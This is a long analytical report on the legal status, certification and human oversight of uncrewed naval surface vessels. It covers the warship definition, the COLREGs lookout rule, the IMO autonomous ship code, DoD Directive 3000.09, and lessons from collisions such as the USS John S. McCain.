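Under Article 29 of UNCLOS, a warship must belong to a state's armed forces, bear the marks of its nationality, be commanded by a commissioned officer, and be "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". These conditions go back to the effort to separate navies from privateers, private ships that governments licensed to plunder. States outlawed privateering in the Paris Declaration of 1856.

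A navy can put markings and a flag on an uncrewed ship, so the dispute over whether it is a warship is about the officer and the crew. *From technology to law* accepts that an officer can command from ashore, because no usual meaning of "command" requires the officer to be aboard. It rejects software as the commanding officer, since only a person can hold a commission, and concludes that a fully autonomous craft with no human overseeing it does not meet the definition of a warship. That seems too strict for a ship under emission control whose officer set its orders and limits beforehand, since a captain remains in command even while asleep.

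The crew requirement is harder to meet. *From technology to law* argues that sailors must be physically aboard, so even a remotely operated craft fails the requirement. But the U.S. Navy's *The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022), issued jointly with the Marine Corps and the Coast Guard, states that there is "no requirement [that] the commanding officer or crew be physically on board". The 2025 edition of the Newport Manual, a U.S. Naval War College guide to the law of naval warfare, agrees. However, the manual is not neutral. According to Just Security's *The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare Facilitates Interoperability*, any bias in it is towards the actual practice of major maritime powers.

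The American reading is defensible, because Article 29 does not specify where the crew must be. *From technology to law* treats physical presence as an explicit requirement for the crew but not for the commander, although Article 29 places neither aboard. The drafters surely imagined a crew on the ship, since they knew of no other kind of warship. But if their purpose was to keep private fighters out of naval war, sailors under military discipline who control the ship from shore serve that purpose about as well.

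Contractors controlling a ship from a console would not count as a crew under military discipline, which leaves the American position more open to challenge. Lawfare asks whether having a civilian master mariner aboard a US military USV affects its legal status, after reports of such mariners on Ranger and Mariner. If crew discipline is the test, an empty ship controlled by naval officers has a better claim to be a warship than one with only civilians on the bridge. Australia's planned ships could avoid the problem by taking sailors aboard. *Australia wants navy boats with lots of weapons, but no crew* (McKenzie, 2024) considers it clear that crewless vessels can be ships but less clear that they can be warships.

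Whether a USV is a warship matters less for collision avoidance than for war, because the COLREGs bind it either way. A state-owned USV can also have a claim to immunity without being a warship, since UNCLOS gives immunity to other government ships on non-commercial service. Ships of all states have the right of innocent passage through another country's territorial sea. But only warships have belligerent rights. Kraska, in *The 2022 Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations*, notes that the handbook extends these rights to uncrewed ships, which could search vessels for contraband, capture enemy merchant ships and attack military targets. An attack on a warship can also give its state a right of self-defence that an attack on a weapon would not by itself create.

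If an armed USV is a weapon instead, the nearest precedent may be the naval mine. Under a 1907 convention, an unanchored contact mine must become harmless within an hour after its user loses control. *From technology to law* proposes the same limit for uncrewed sea drones that lose contact with their operators. The US Navy, however, wants ships that continue the mission without a link. The limit makes sense for a small boat packed with explosives. A 180-foot ship could safely disarm its weapons after an hour, but if it also shut down its engines and avoidance software, it would endanger everyone nearby.

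The Newport Manual treats remotely controlled, expendable boats full of explosives as weapons but allows that other uncrewed craft may be warships. *From technology to law* correctly objects that Article 29 does not make this distinction. The distinction is still workable, and states may adopt something like it. The Lowy Institute's *South China Sea's next legal frontier* expects state practice to decide the matter, as it did for submarines, but warns that countries without such ships may contest their legality in the meantime.

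### A lookout "by sight and hearing"

Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout by sight, hearing and all other available means. According to MySailing's *COLREGS*, sailors have always taken this to mean human senses, which would put any ship without a watchkeeper in breach. The article also notes that the rules address vessels rather than people, so equipment might fulfil the duty.

American law gives some support to the stricter reading. When Congress enacted the rules for inland waters, it explained that electronic observations such as radar were not meant to replace visual ones. According to MarineLink, US courts have also held that only the human eye can establish that two vessels are "in sight" of one another. But those statements were about radar, which, unlike a camera, cannot show the lights and shapes that tell a sailor what the other vessel is doing. The COLREGs define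 neither sight nor hearing, and the lookout's stated purpose is a full appraisal of the situation and the risk of collision.

The purpose of Rule 5 supports using cameras for lookout only if they work. Software that misses small boats at night does not keep a proper lookout, even if Rule 5 allows software to keep one. A USV without microphones would fail the rule's hearing requirement on almost any reading.

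A remote operator watching live video falls between the two readings, since a human is looking, though not from the ship. The IMO's voluntary code for autonomous cargo ships allows remote operators to keep the watch from a control centre, and a government may treat that centre as directly associated with the bridge. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records a view that the second provision should wait for operational experience, but the committee kept it. The code shows how governments are inclined to read Rule 5, but it does not amend the COLREGs, so it does not settle what a court would decide. A lookout kept by software alone has less support than one kept by a remote operator.

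Whether Rule 5 requires a human lookout could decide a lawsuit. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's 1873 decision in *The Pennsylvania*, a ship that broke a safety rule before a collision must show that the breach could not have been a cause. If a human lookout is required, the Navy would start every case about an unsupervised USV with that burden. It would have to prove that a sailor on lookout would have made no difference, which would be very difficult without good recordings.

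Under Rule 3, vessels are "in sight" of one another when one "can be observed visually from the other", so observation in one direction is enough. If a ferry's officer can see the USV, the ordinary steering rules apply to both, whether or not detection by the USV's cameras legally counts as sight. The test is harder to apply when two uncrewed ships meet, or when a thermal camera detects a ship through haze too thick for a person to see through. In haze, the other crew will apply the fog rule, under which neither ship is the stand-on vessel. A USV that counted the thermal image as sight might hold its course as the stand-on vessel, so its software should switch to the fog rule based on what a person could see.

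An article for the U.S. Naval Institute argues that conflict between USVs and the lookout rule (Rule 5) invites seizures, and that the United States should press for new rules. In September 2022 an Iranian frigate seized two American Saildrones in the Red Sea, saying they endangered shipping, and returned them without their cameras. A clearer Rule 5 would remove one excuse for seizure but would probably not stop a navy that wanted the cameras. Government ships are also already immune from boarding, even if their lookout is poor.

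### What the IMO code asks for

The IMO adopted its code at a meeting from 13 to 22 May 2026, and the code took effect as a voluntary instrument on 1 July. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) says a mandatory version is to be adopted by 1 July 2030 and enter into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called that timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036. The working group agreed that the date was ambitious but kept it. Governments are first supposed to gather experience with the voluntary code, but the committee ran out of time in May and left the plan for doing so to its December 2026 meeting.

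The code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), and governments may apply it to smaller ones where practicable. It excludes warships, naval auxiliaries and other government ships on non-commercial service. The mandatory version will probably exclude warships too, because the IMO plans to attach it to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), which does not cover them.

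No navy appears to have publicly adopted the code as a benchmark for its own ships. It could still serve as one for peacetime passages, with the adjustments suggested in the last column of the table.

| Subject | What the code asks for | Complication for a warship |
|---|---|---|
| Voyage plan | The master approves the plan and every change | Under radio silence the ship may have to change its route without asking |
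| Avoiding collisions | Timely action under the COLREGs that creates no other intolerable risk | None in peacetime |
| Responsibility | One human master at a time, aboard or ashore, with the means to intervene | The master cannot intervene while the link is down |
| Remote operators | Seafarers' qualifications plus training in remote operation | Navies set their own qualifications |
| Communications | Full capacity after any single failure | Jamming can affect several channels at once |
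| Operating envelope | Stated waters, traffic, weather and connectivity; systems detect when they leave their limits | An enemy can change the conditions deliberately |
| Fallback | Predefined states that designers can test | A stopped ship may be captured |
| Software updates | A new survey after a major change | Frequent updates would need frequent surveys |

The code's goals include no minimum passing distance or tolerable failure rate. The standard is instead the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship", so a navy that adopted the code would still have to choose those numbers.

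Its certificates may be more useful to navies than its technical goals. Each ship needs a certificate, and its control centre needs a separate one for each ship it operates. If a centre with one ship takes on a second, the government may have to review the centre's approval. Before full-scale trials, a government can issue provisional certificates limited to a stated period and area. This would suit a navy that allows its USVs into harder waters step by step.

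The code also reflects a civil industry that expects people to stay involved. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026), a vice president of the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), writes that attention has shifted from fully unmanned ships to supervised and remotely supported ones. Civil rules will therefore help navies least with their hardest case, a ship alone in traffic under radio silence.

### What replaces a civil certificate

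A merchant ship's flag state is responsible for its safety certificates. It often delegates the inspections to a classification society, a private organisation that writes technical rules for ships and checks that ships meet them. Governments left warships out of this system partly to keep foreign inspectors away from secret equipment. Warships also have to do things that civil rules discourage, such as storing explosives near the crew and sailing without lights.

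Inside a navy, a technical authority takes the flag state's place. It approves the design standards, decides when a ship may depart from them and accepts the remaining risk. Many navies also use the Naval Ship Code, the naval counterpart of SOLAS, which NATO publishes as ANEP-77. It sets goals for areas such as structure, stability, fire safety and navigation. Each navy chooses whether to apply the code and names the body that certifies compliance. Much of the code is about keeping the people aboard alive, and those parts have little bearing on an uncrewed ship like Defiant.

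Classification societies supply more detailed rules. ABS, Norway's DNV and Britain's Lloyd's Register all have rules for naval ships, and ABS wrote its Naval Vessel Rules with the US Navy in the early 2000s. All three have also published separate rules or guidance for autonomous craft. Lloyd's Register issued a code for unmanned marine systems in 2017, ABS published a guide to autonomous and remote-control functions in 2021, and DNV introduced class notations in 2025 that distinguish remote control, decision support, supervised autonomy and full autonomy.

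A buyer has to check which rules a certificate refers to. A naval hull certificate is good evidence that the ship is structurally sound, but it may not cover whether the software can avoid other vessels. An autonomy certificate from civil shipping may assume that the ship has a working communications link and that its radar is always on.

### The American and British routes

In the United States, the Navy handles most of the approvals itself. Where section 227 applies, the Secretary of the Navy and the Senior Technical Authority certify the critical subsystems. The Navy's Board of Inspection and Survey examines new ships before the Navy accepts them. The Coast Guard inspects American merchant ships but not the Navy's own vessels. However, if a company owns and operates a USV and sells the Navy only its services, the vessel is harder to describe as a warship, and civil inspection rules may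 apply to it.

The United Kingdom separates the roles somewhat further. The Defence Maritime Regulator writes and enforces safety rules for military shipping. It belongs to the Defence Safety Authority, which is part of the Ministry of Defence but outside the Royal Navy's chain of command. A separate group of specialists, the Naval Authority, certifies ships against specific hazards, such as structural failure, loss of stability and fire. It often relies on surveys by classification societies. Named senior officers, called duty holders, are personally answerable for reducing risks to life as far as is reasonably practicable.

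British duty holders must consider risks to people outside the navy as well as to their own sailors. This requirement suits uncrewed ships, because everyone at risk may be on other vessels. But the British regulator still answers to the ministry that buys the ships, and neither country appears to have published a pass mark for contact avoidance.

### When the navy certifies its own ship

A navy may write the requirement for a USV, pay for its development, operate it and then certify it as safe. If the programme is late and the trial results are ambiguous, officials who need the ship are likely to interpret the results favourably, even if they act in good faith. Section 227 has this weakness because Congress gave the certification to the Secretary of the Navy instead of an outside official.

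The usual reply is that outsiders lack access and understanding. An inspector of merchant ships may not be allowed to know a naval radar's range or how the ship behaves under electronic attack, and might reject manoeuvres that are routine in a fleet, such as steaming about 50 metres from another ship to refuel. This is a strong argument for leaving wartime functions to the navy.

The case for letting navies certify their own ships is much weaker for a peacetime passage through a shipping lane. The relevant evidence is how reliably the ship detects fishing boats, how quickly it turns and what it does when a yacht fails to give way. Merchant officers and civil inspectors know more about that traffic than most weapons engineers do. Where the sensor data are secret, inspectors with security clearance can examine them and publish only the result. Navies already give classification societies access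 to warships for surveys.

A classification society would not be fully independent either, because the shipbuilder or owner normally pays its fees and can choose a competitor next time. In the United States, the Coast Guard may be a better candidate. It is an armed service that has personnel with security clearances and long experience with the COLREGs, and in peacetime it belongs to a different department from the Navy. It would need more software specialists and enough staff to reassess ships after major updates.

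An outside body could then certify the USV for peacetime passage in stated waters, traffic and weather, while the navy alone would decide when a war justified exceeding those limits. The navy would still control the military risk, but it would no longer be the only judge of the risk to other people's ships.

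## Human oversight of autonomous ship control

Whoever certifies an uncrewed ship must also decide how closely people need to oversee it. "Human oversight" can mean a sailor approving every turn or an inquiry after a collision, and these place very different demands on the ship, its communications link and its operators.

### Four forms of oversight

An operator can approve each manoeuvre before the ship makes it, or supervise the software and step in when necessary. A commander can set limits in advance, such as where the ship may sail and how fast. Afterwards, someone can answer for the result to a court, an inquiry or a superior officer.

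| Form of oversight | What it depends on | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each manoeuvre | A constant link and prompt answers | The operator answers late, or approves out of habit |
| Supervising, with power to intervene | A link, a clear picture and steady attention | The operator misses the one moment that matters |
| Setting limits in advance | Foresight, and software that detects when the ship reaches a limit | The ship meets conditions that nobody foresaw |
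| Answering afterwards | Recordings and a named person | It comes too late for anyone already hurt |

Writers on military autonomy often describe a person as "in the loop" when they approve the software's actions, "on the loop" when they supervise it, and "out of the loop" when it acts alone. The last term is misleading for a ship, because people still decide where it operates, how fast it travels and what orders it follows.

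The approval process also needs a rule for when the operator doesn't respond. In the earlier crossing example, the ship has about eight and a half minutes before impact and should turn to starboard well before then. If the software needs the operator's consent to turn, a distracted operator or a dropped link leaves the ship on its collision course. If the operator has a veto instead, the ship turns on time unless someone objects. A veto suits contact avoidance because doing nothing is often the most dangerous choice. A weapon should instead require consent, so that it does not fire if nobody answers.

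### Control of navigation and control of weapons

The main US directive on autonomy in weapons covers the use of force but not ordinary navigation. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) updates a policy from November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive requires weapon systems to be designed so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate".

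Under the directive, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it. If an operator can stop the engagement, the system is "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. A ship could therefore steer itself across an ocean with nobody watching and still carry only semi-autonomous missiles.

The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, autonomous or not, or to autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. It therefore does not cover a medium USV that carries only sensors, even if no one supervises its steering. If the Navy replaces the sensor container with a missile container, the directive covers the missiles and probably the ship too, as an armed platform. Even then, it has little bearing on contact avoidance. It lists software errors, jamming and human mistakes as causes of failure,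 but it measures the harm in "unintended engagements". These are uses of force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target, so an accidental collision with a yacht would not count.

This distinction is less clear for a boat packed with explosives, because steering it into a ship is the attack. Such a boat is an autonomous weapon system if it selects its own target, but it may fall under the directive's exclusion for manually guided munitions if an operator steers it all the way.

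Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed autonomous vessels are exempt from this review if they engage only materiel (roughly, equipment). A USV could therefore carry a gun that selects and shoots down incoming drones without this review, provided that an operator can stop it. The exemption is hard to rely on during radio silence or after the link is lost, because the operator cannot then stop the gun.

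Some of the directive's requirements would also suit navigation software. Operators must have clear feedback on a system's status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off, and testers must check that critical safety features still work after a software change. Similar rules for navigation would have addressed the accidental activation off California in June 2025. The directive itself seems not to have covered the GARC, which was a test boat and, as far as the public accounts show, unarmed.

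Human judgment about the use of force also depends on contact management. If the software labels a fishing boat as an attack craft, the planner may apply the wrong steering rule, and the person deciding whether to fire sees the same wrong label. Human control of the weapon gives less protection if that person has no independent view of the target.

The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered a new version within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Jack Shanahan, a retired general, told Breaking Defense that modest changes were feasible in that time but a sweeping overhaul would be hard to do properly. The deadline fell on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement. *Defining Autonomy* proposes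 that the definition of an autonomous weapon include software that selects targets and directs other machines. A proposal in Just Security favors tighter definitions over an overhaul, and neither proposal would cover software that only steers a ship.

### The Baltimore collision

On 7 August 2024, an autonomous GARC under test in Baltimore struck a rowing scull while a safety crew watched from another vessel. The Coast Guard investigated the collision.

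Sculls are difficult contacts for both software and people. These narrow racing boats sit low in the water and reflect little radar. The rower faces the stern and has to look over a shoulder to see ahead, so a test team that shares the water with rowers cannot count on them to notice a fast boat and move.

To prevent such a collision, an observer on a second boat has to see the scull, realise that the test boat will not avoid it, decide to intervene and send a stop command. The test boat then has to slow to a stop. Realising that the boat will not turn is probably the hardest step, because until the last moment a boat that will turn late looks the same as one that will not turn at all.

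In an invented example, a test boat runs at 20 knots and should begin its turn 100 metres from a scull. An observer who waits to see the turn has a little under 10 seconds left if the boat fails to make it. If the observer takes 8 seconds to react and send the stop command, the boat covers 82 metres in that time and would need another 26 metres to slow steadily to a stop over the next 5 seconds, so it hits the scull. An observer who acts at 200 metres has 19 seconds, but interrupts a test in which the software might have turned correctly. Before the test, the team can set a distance at which the observer must stop the boat, whatever the observer expects it to do next.

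An observer in a following boat will find it hard to judge the gap between two objects ahead. Someone aboard the test boat has a better view and can reach a physical stop switch, though a 16-foot boat may have no safe place for a passenger. Closing the test area to other boats protects rowers without relying on anyone's reactions.

The Baltimore collision shows that watching from nearby is not enough. It does not show how often observers prevent collisions, since successful interventions rarely make the news. Safety personnel aboard two larger ships stepped in 13 times during the 2023 Pacific exercise, but nobody has published how many of those interventions were necessary.

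Three days after Baltimore, another autonomous craft, a SeaTrac belonging to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), hit a 45-foot pleasure boat near Monroe, Michigan. The two vessels had to be towed ashore still stuck together. According to NOAA (2024), the Coast Guard asked for details of the SeaTrac's operations, lighting and collision avoidance system. NOAA's notice gives no cause, so the collision is not evidence for or against supervision.

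### Do people notice the unexpected?

The argument for close supervision has three premises: people notice things that software misses, they can act in time, and someone must be responsible for the ship.

People are good at recognising situations that programmers did not anticipate. An officer who sees a row of small buoys and a crowd on the shore may guess that a race is about to start. Software trained to recognise boats and buoys could track every object correctly and still fail to predict that thirty dinghies will turn at once.

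Operators find it hard to stay alert when almost nothing happens. In the 1940s, as part of his research on wartime radar operators, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer moving in equal steps around a blank dial and report its occasional double steps. They missed about 16 per cent in the first half hour and about 26 per cent in the second, after which their performance declined only slightly. The task was duller than watching ships, but the double steps came every few minutes, far more often than a supervisor of good software would have to intervene. If the software needs one correction every 500 hours, as in an earlier example, an operator on eight-hour watches will have to make one about every 62 watches.

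Better software makes it harder for operators to take control when they are needed. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people only the hardest cases and takes away the practice they need for them, because it does the easy work itself. An operator who has not steered a ship for months may have to take over in the middle of a three-vessel encounter.

A remote supervisor also sees mostly what the ship's own sensors send. If a small boat is one pixel wide in the camera image, the supervisor and the software will probably both miss it. A shore radar or an observer on a chase boat provides an independent view, which adds much more than a second person watching the same video.

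Crews aboard a ship can also fail to notice other vessels. On 8 August 2022, the US Coast Guard cutter Winslow Griesser, with a crew of 21, was travelling at 28 knots when it collided with a small boat, the Desakata, about four miles off Puerto Rico. The collision killed one of the two people on the boat and injured the other (The Maritime Executive, 2023). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that neither vessel had kept a proper lookout, according to Marine Link's *Inadequate Lookout Leads to Collision Between Coast Guard Cutter and Small Boat* (2023).

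The premise therefore holds only when the person watching is alert and has a good view. To keep operators alert, navies can shorten watches and give them useful tasks. They can also measure attention by adding simulated boats to the operator's display, much as airports test baggage screeners with images of fake weapons. The simulated boats must never reach the planner, or the ship will swerve to avoid them.

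### Can a supervisor act in time?

A reasonable allowance for one intervention by a remote operator is 10 seconds: one for the video to arrive and the command to return, four to notice and understand the problem, three to decide, and two for the rudder or engine to respond. In that time, a boat at 30 knots covers about 154 metres. A faster link would save little time. Even through a geostationary satellite, about 36,000 kilometres up, the video and command signals together take only about half a second to travel.

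| Delay before the boat responds | Distance covered at 8 knots | Distance covered at 30 knots | Gap closed at 30 knots, head-on with a boat at 25 knots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 8 m | 31 m | 57 m |
| 10 seconds | 41 m | 154 m | 283 m |
| 26 seconds | 107 m | 401 m | 736 m |

The delay in the last row is realistic for some people. In a driving-simulator experiment that Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton published in 2017, 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control of an automated car when there was no emergency. They might have been quicker in an emergency, but they were already at the wheel with the road in front of them. A ship operator who has been watching a different vessel must first work out where this one is, what surrounds it and which contacts it is already avoiding.

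A supervisor has much more time when large ships meet on the open sea. In the eight-and-a-half-minute crossing, the supervisor could study the radar for two minutes and still order a safe turn. But the software also has the most time in such an encounter to collect radar sweeps and correct its first estimates. When a kayak appears from behind a moored ship, the supervisor and the software may both have only a few seconds, and the software will usually react first if it has detected the kayak.

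A human supervisor can therefore correct a bad plan, but is a poor last defence against a sudden close encounter. Slowing the boat helps more than improving the operator's screen. At 8 knots, the boat travels 41 metres during the same 10-second delay, and it stops sooner once it receives the command.

### Who answers for a collision?

When an uncrewed naval ship hits a yacht, the victims want compensation, the navy needs to prevent a repeat, and a court or superior officer may want to punish carelessness. Victims can be compensated even if nobody was watching the ship. In the United States, the Public Vessels Act of 1925 lets people sue the government for damage caused by its ships. But to prevent a repeat or punish carelessness, someone has to work out which decision went wrong and who made it.

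A defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for using AI tools lawfully. Because the chain of command includes many people, it is fairer to assign responsibility for a collision to those who could have prevented it with the information, time and authority they had.

| What went wrong | Who should mainly answer for it |
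|---|---|
| The ship entered waters outside its operating envelope because its orders sent it there | The officer who approved the voyage |
| The software missed a type of boat that testers had hardly tried | The official who accepted the test evidence |
| The supplier knew of a fault and did not report it | The company |
| The operator ignored a clear alert for two minutes | The operator |
| The operator received the alert five seconds before impact | Whoever decided when the software should call for help |

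The last two rows differ only in timing, yet an inquiry could easily blame the operator in both. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash, for an operator who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. Adding a supervisor mainly to have someone responsible makes this more likely and doesn't make the people on the yacht any safer.

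A human must be responsible for what an uncrewed ship does, but this does not by itself require constant supervision. A captain remains responsible while asleep because the captain chose the watch officers, wrote their orders and can explain both. The officer in charge of a USV can be responsible in the same way after setting its limits and checking the evidence that its software is safe. Fewer people will witness what the ship does, so it needs good recordings of its sensor data, its planned manoeuvres and every command it received.

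### Jammed links, radio silence and shared operators

The risk of jamming is a strong reason to build ships that can navigate alone, but it does not justify leaving them unsupervised in peacetime while their links work. Advocates of less supervision argue that a ship that needs constant human help will fail when the navy needs it most. CSIS calls the continuous link to an operator the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems, including USVs, most of which become useless once an opponent cuts the link. In peacetime, however, supervision over a working link adds little burden and provides evidence about the software.

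Radio silence is a better argument, since sending video to a supervisor can reveal the ship's position, but most peacetime passages do not require it. Even a silent ship can receive orders. If a commander learns from an aircraft or another ship that a USV is heading for a fishing fleet, the commander can order it to stop without asking it to transmit, provided that the commander is free to transmit. The ship cannot acknowledge the order, so commanders should limit such orders to simple actions such as stopping or turning away.

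If every USV needs its own operator around the clock, a navy saves far less manpower and money than it hoped. MUNIN, a European research project on crewless cargo ships that ended in 2015, planned for one shore operator to monitor six ships. That ratio was a design assumption for long ocean voyages, so it doesn't show that one operator can safely monitor six warships in traffic.

How many ships one person can supervise depends on how often two of them need help at once. If each of *n* ships needs the operator's full attention for a share *p* of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least two need it together is

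P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹.

Suppose one operator supervises several ships on the open ocean, and each needs attention 5 per cent of the time. With six ships, two or more would need the operator at once about 3.3 per cent of the time, or 47 minutes a day. Near a busy coast, each ship might need attention 40 per cent of the time. Two ships would then need the operator at once 16 per cent of the time, and with three ships, two or more would do so 35 per cent of the time. These figures would be higher for ships sailing together, because fog or a crowded strait would affect them all at once.

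Sharing the work helps a little. Two operators jointly supervising twelve ocean-going ships would have more calls than they could handle about 2 per cent of the time, compared with 3.3 per cent for an operator supervising six ships alone. But sharing also means that control passes between people more often, which carries its own risk.

### The collision of the USS John S. McCain

The remaining argument for less supervision is that crewed ships also collide. Before its collision early on 21 August 2017, the destroyer John S. McCain entered the approaches to the Singapore Strait with ten people on its bridge, including its captain. The captain had not called the extra specialists who normally join the watch in confined waters, according to The Maritime Executive's *USS McCain* (2017).

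The ship's steering system was in a backup manual mode that lacked a safeguard against accidentally moving control between stations. While the crew were moving engine control from the helm to the neighbouring lee helm, a sailor unintentionally moved steering control there too. The helmsman reported that the ship had lost steering, but steering control was available throughout, according to the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*.

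The sailor at the lee helm then slowed only the port engines. With more thrust on its starboard side, the destroyer turned faster to port, towards the tanker Alnic MC. Nobody on the bridge was checking how the lee helmsman carried out orders, so nobody noticed the mismatch, according to the NTSB findings reprinted by PassageMaker. As the crew tried to regain control, sailors at a steering station in the stern briefly put the rudder to port, which delayed the turn away from the tanker.

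The ships collided about three minutes after the helmsman's report, according to GlobalSpec. The Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* reports that ten sailors died, 48 were injured, and the damage exceeded $223 million. The crew could still have prevented the collision half a minute before impact, according to the Washington Examiner's *'30 seconds': Deadly USS McCain collision could have been avoided*. Several watchkeepers were severely fatigued, and some did not know a collision was coming until it happened.

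The NTSB concluded that the tanker's master could not reasonably have recognised the emergency until it was too late. But according to Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision*, Singapore's investigators found that insufficient action by the tanker's crew had contributed to the collision. The destroyer's crew had not warned nearby ships that they believed they had lost steering, although Navy procedure required it. An uncrewed ship that loses steering needs to send that warning automatically so that other captains can allow for the fault.

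The collision shows that a large crew with the captain present can lose control of a ship whose steering gear works. An uncrewed ship therefore has to match or beat a human watch that sometimes fails. But one collision is not enough to estimate how often human watches fail. To compare them with uncrewed ships, a navy would need the rates of collisions and close passes per encounter for both in similar waters.

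The details also weaken the case for removing people without changing the rest of the system. The accident began with a transfer of control between stations, and remote supervision adds more transfers. A USV may pass from a dockside operator to a control centre and then to a destroyer, and at each handover both operators could believe the other is steering. The backup mode removed a safeguard, much as an operator did by mistakenly releasing a lock before the June 2025 capsizing. In both cases the people nearest the danger did not know which station or program had control.

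The Naval Safety Command lists the decision to transfer engine control in a congested waterway among the failures. A navy could apply this lesson to USVs by completing every planned handover in open water, before the ship reaches traffic. The new operator would confirm control with a small change of course or speed, and the previous operator would keep watching until the ship responded.

The Navy and the NTSB assigned responsibility for the McCain collision differently. The Navy charged the destroyer's commander with offences that included negligent homicide. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective operational oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. It listed the bridge team's confusion and the steering mode as contributing factors. The NTSB's approach is more useful for preventing another accident, because a new commander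 with the same training and steering system could repeat the mistake.

### Who favours which kind of oversight

The Navy officials who buy these ships want them to sail without constant help, as their requirements covering lost links and shared control stations show. Officers who have to sail alongside the ships have published much less, so the buyers' view may not be typical of the fleet.

Legislators have asked for more autonomy in steering and more caution with weapons. These positions are compatible because a ship can avoid traffic autonomously without selecting its own targets. Congress barred the first version of the Navy's planned modular attack craft from having crew support systems, and a House draft would require USVs to operate when communications degrade. In a June letter to the Secretary of Defense about the risks of rapidly rewriting Directive 3000.09, US Senator Gallego (2026)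 asked how the department would protect American and allied forces if a new version shortened testing or limited human judgment over the use of force. By July, a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

Accident investigators focus on how well the watch performs. In the McCain and Winslow Griesser cases, the NTSB blamed training, procedures and lookout, even though both ships had plenty of people aboard. Many mariners follow the traditional reading of the collision regulations, which requires a human lookout who watches and listens. They also face the greatest risk, since they share the water with uncrewed ships and have no say in how navies supervise them.

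Researchers are divided, partly because they study different settings. The maritime study *Foundation models on the bridge* calls for a permanent human override. CSIS, writing about warfare, argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" and wants the military to begin experimenting with autonomy now, in training areas it controls. Close supervision is also least burdensome in a closed training area, so the navy could follow this advice without loosening supervision in public waters.

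### Supervision that varies with traffic and area

Most of these groups could accept a rule under which the amount of supervision changes during the voyage. Civil control centres already plan for something similar, with modes from passive monitoring to direct control. For a medium USV in peacetime, such a plan might look like this, with illustrative figures:

| Part of the voyage | Supervision | Ships per operator | Other limits |
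|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | An operator at the controls and an escort boat with its own stop switch | 1 | 8 knots or less |
| Busy strait or fishing ground | An operator watching continuously | 1 | No planned handovers; wait outside if the link is down |
| Quiet coastal water | Regular checks, with alerts in between | 2 or 3 | Daylight only until the night evidence is good enough |
| Open ocean | Alerts, with a check every few hours | Up to 6 | Call for help at least ten minutes before a predicted close pass |

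Limits on ships per operator are easy to break. When a control centre is short of staff, its managers will be tempted to assign an operator one more ship, and on most nights this will cause no problems. The limit should therefore depend on measured workload, including how often operators answered alerts late, and the centre should have a spare operator for when several ships need help at once.

This plan fits well with permission by area, which allows a ship into harder waters as evidence of its safety grows. In each new area, an operator could watch the ship continuously at first, then check it occasionally once its record there supports the change.

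Software can also adjust the level of supervision, calling an operator when traffic thickens or when its estimates become uncertain. This makes good use of operators' limited attention, but the software will not call an operator about a boat it has not detected. A rule based on the chart does not depend on detection. If rowers often use a river, the operator should be watching before the ship enters it, even when the software's display shows no boats.
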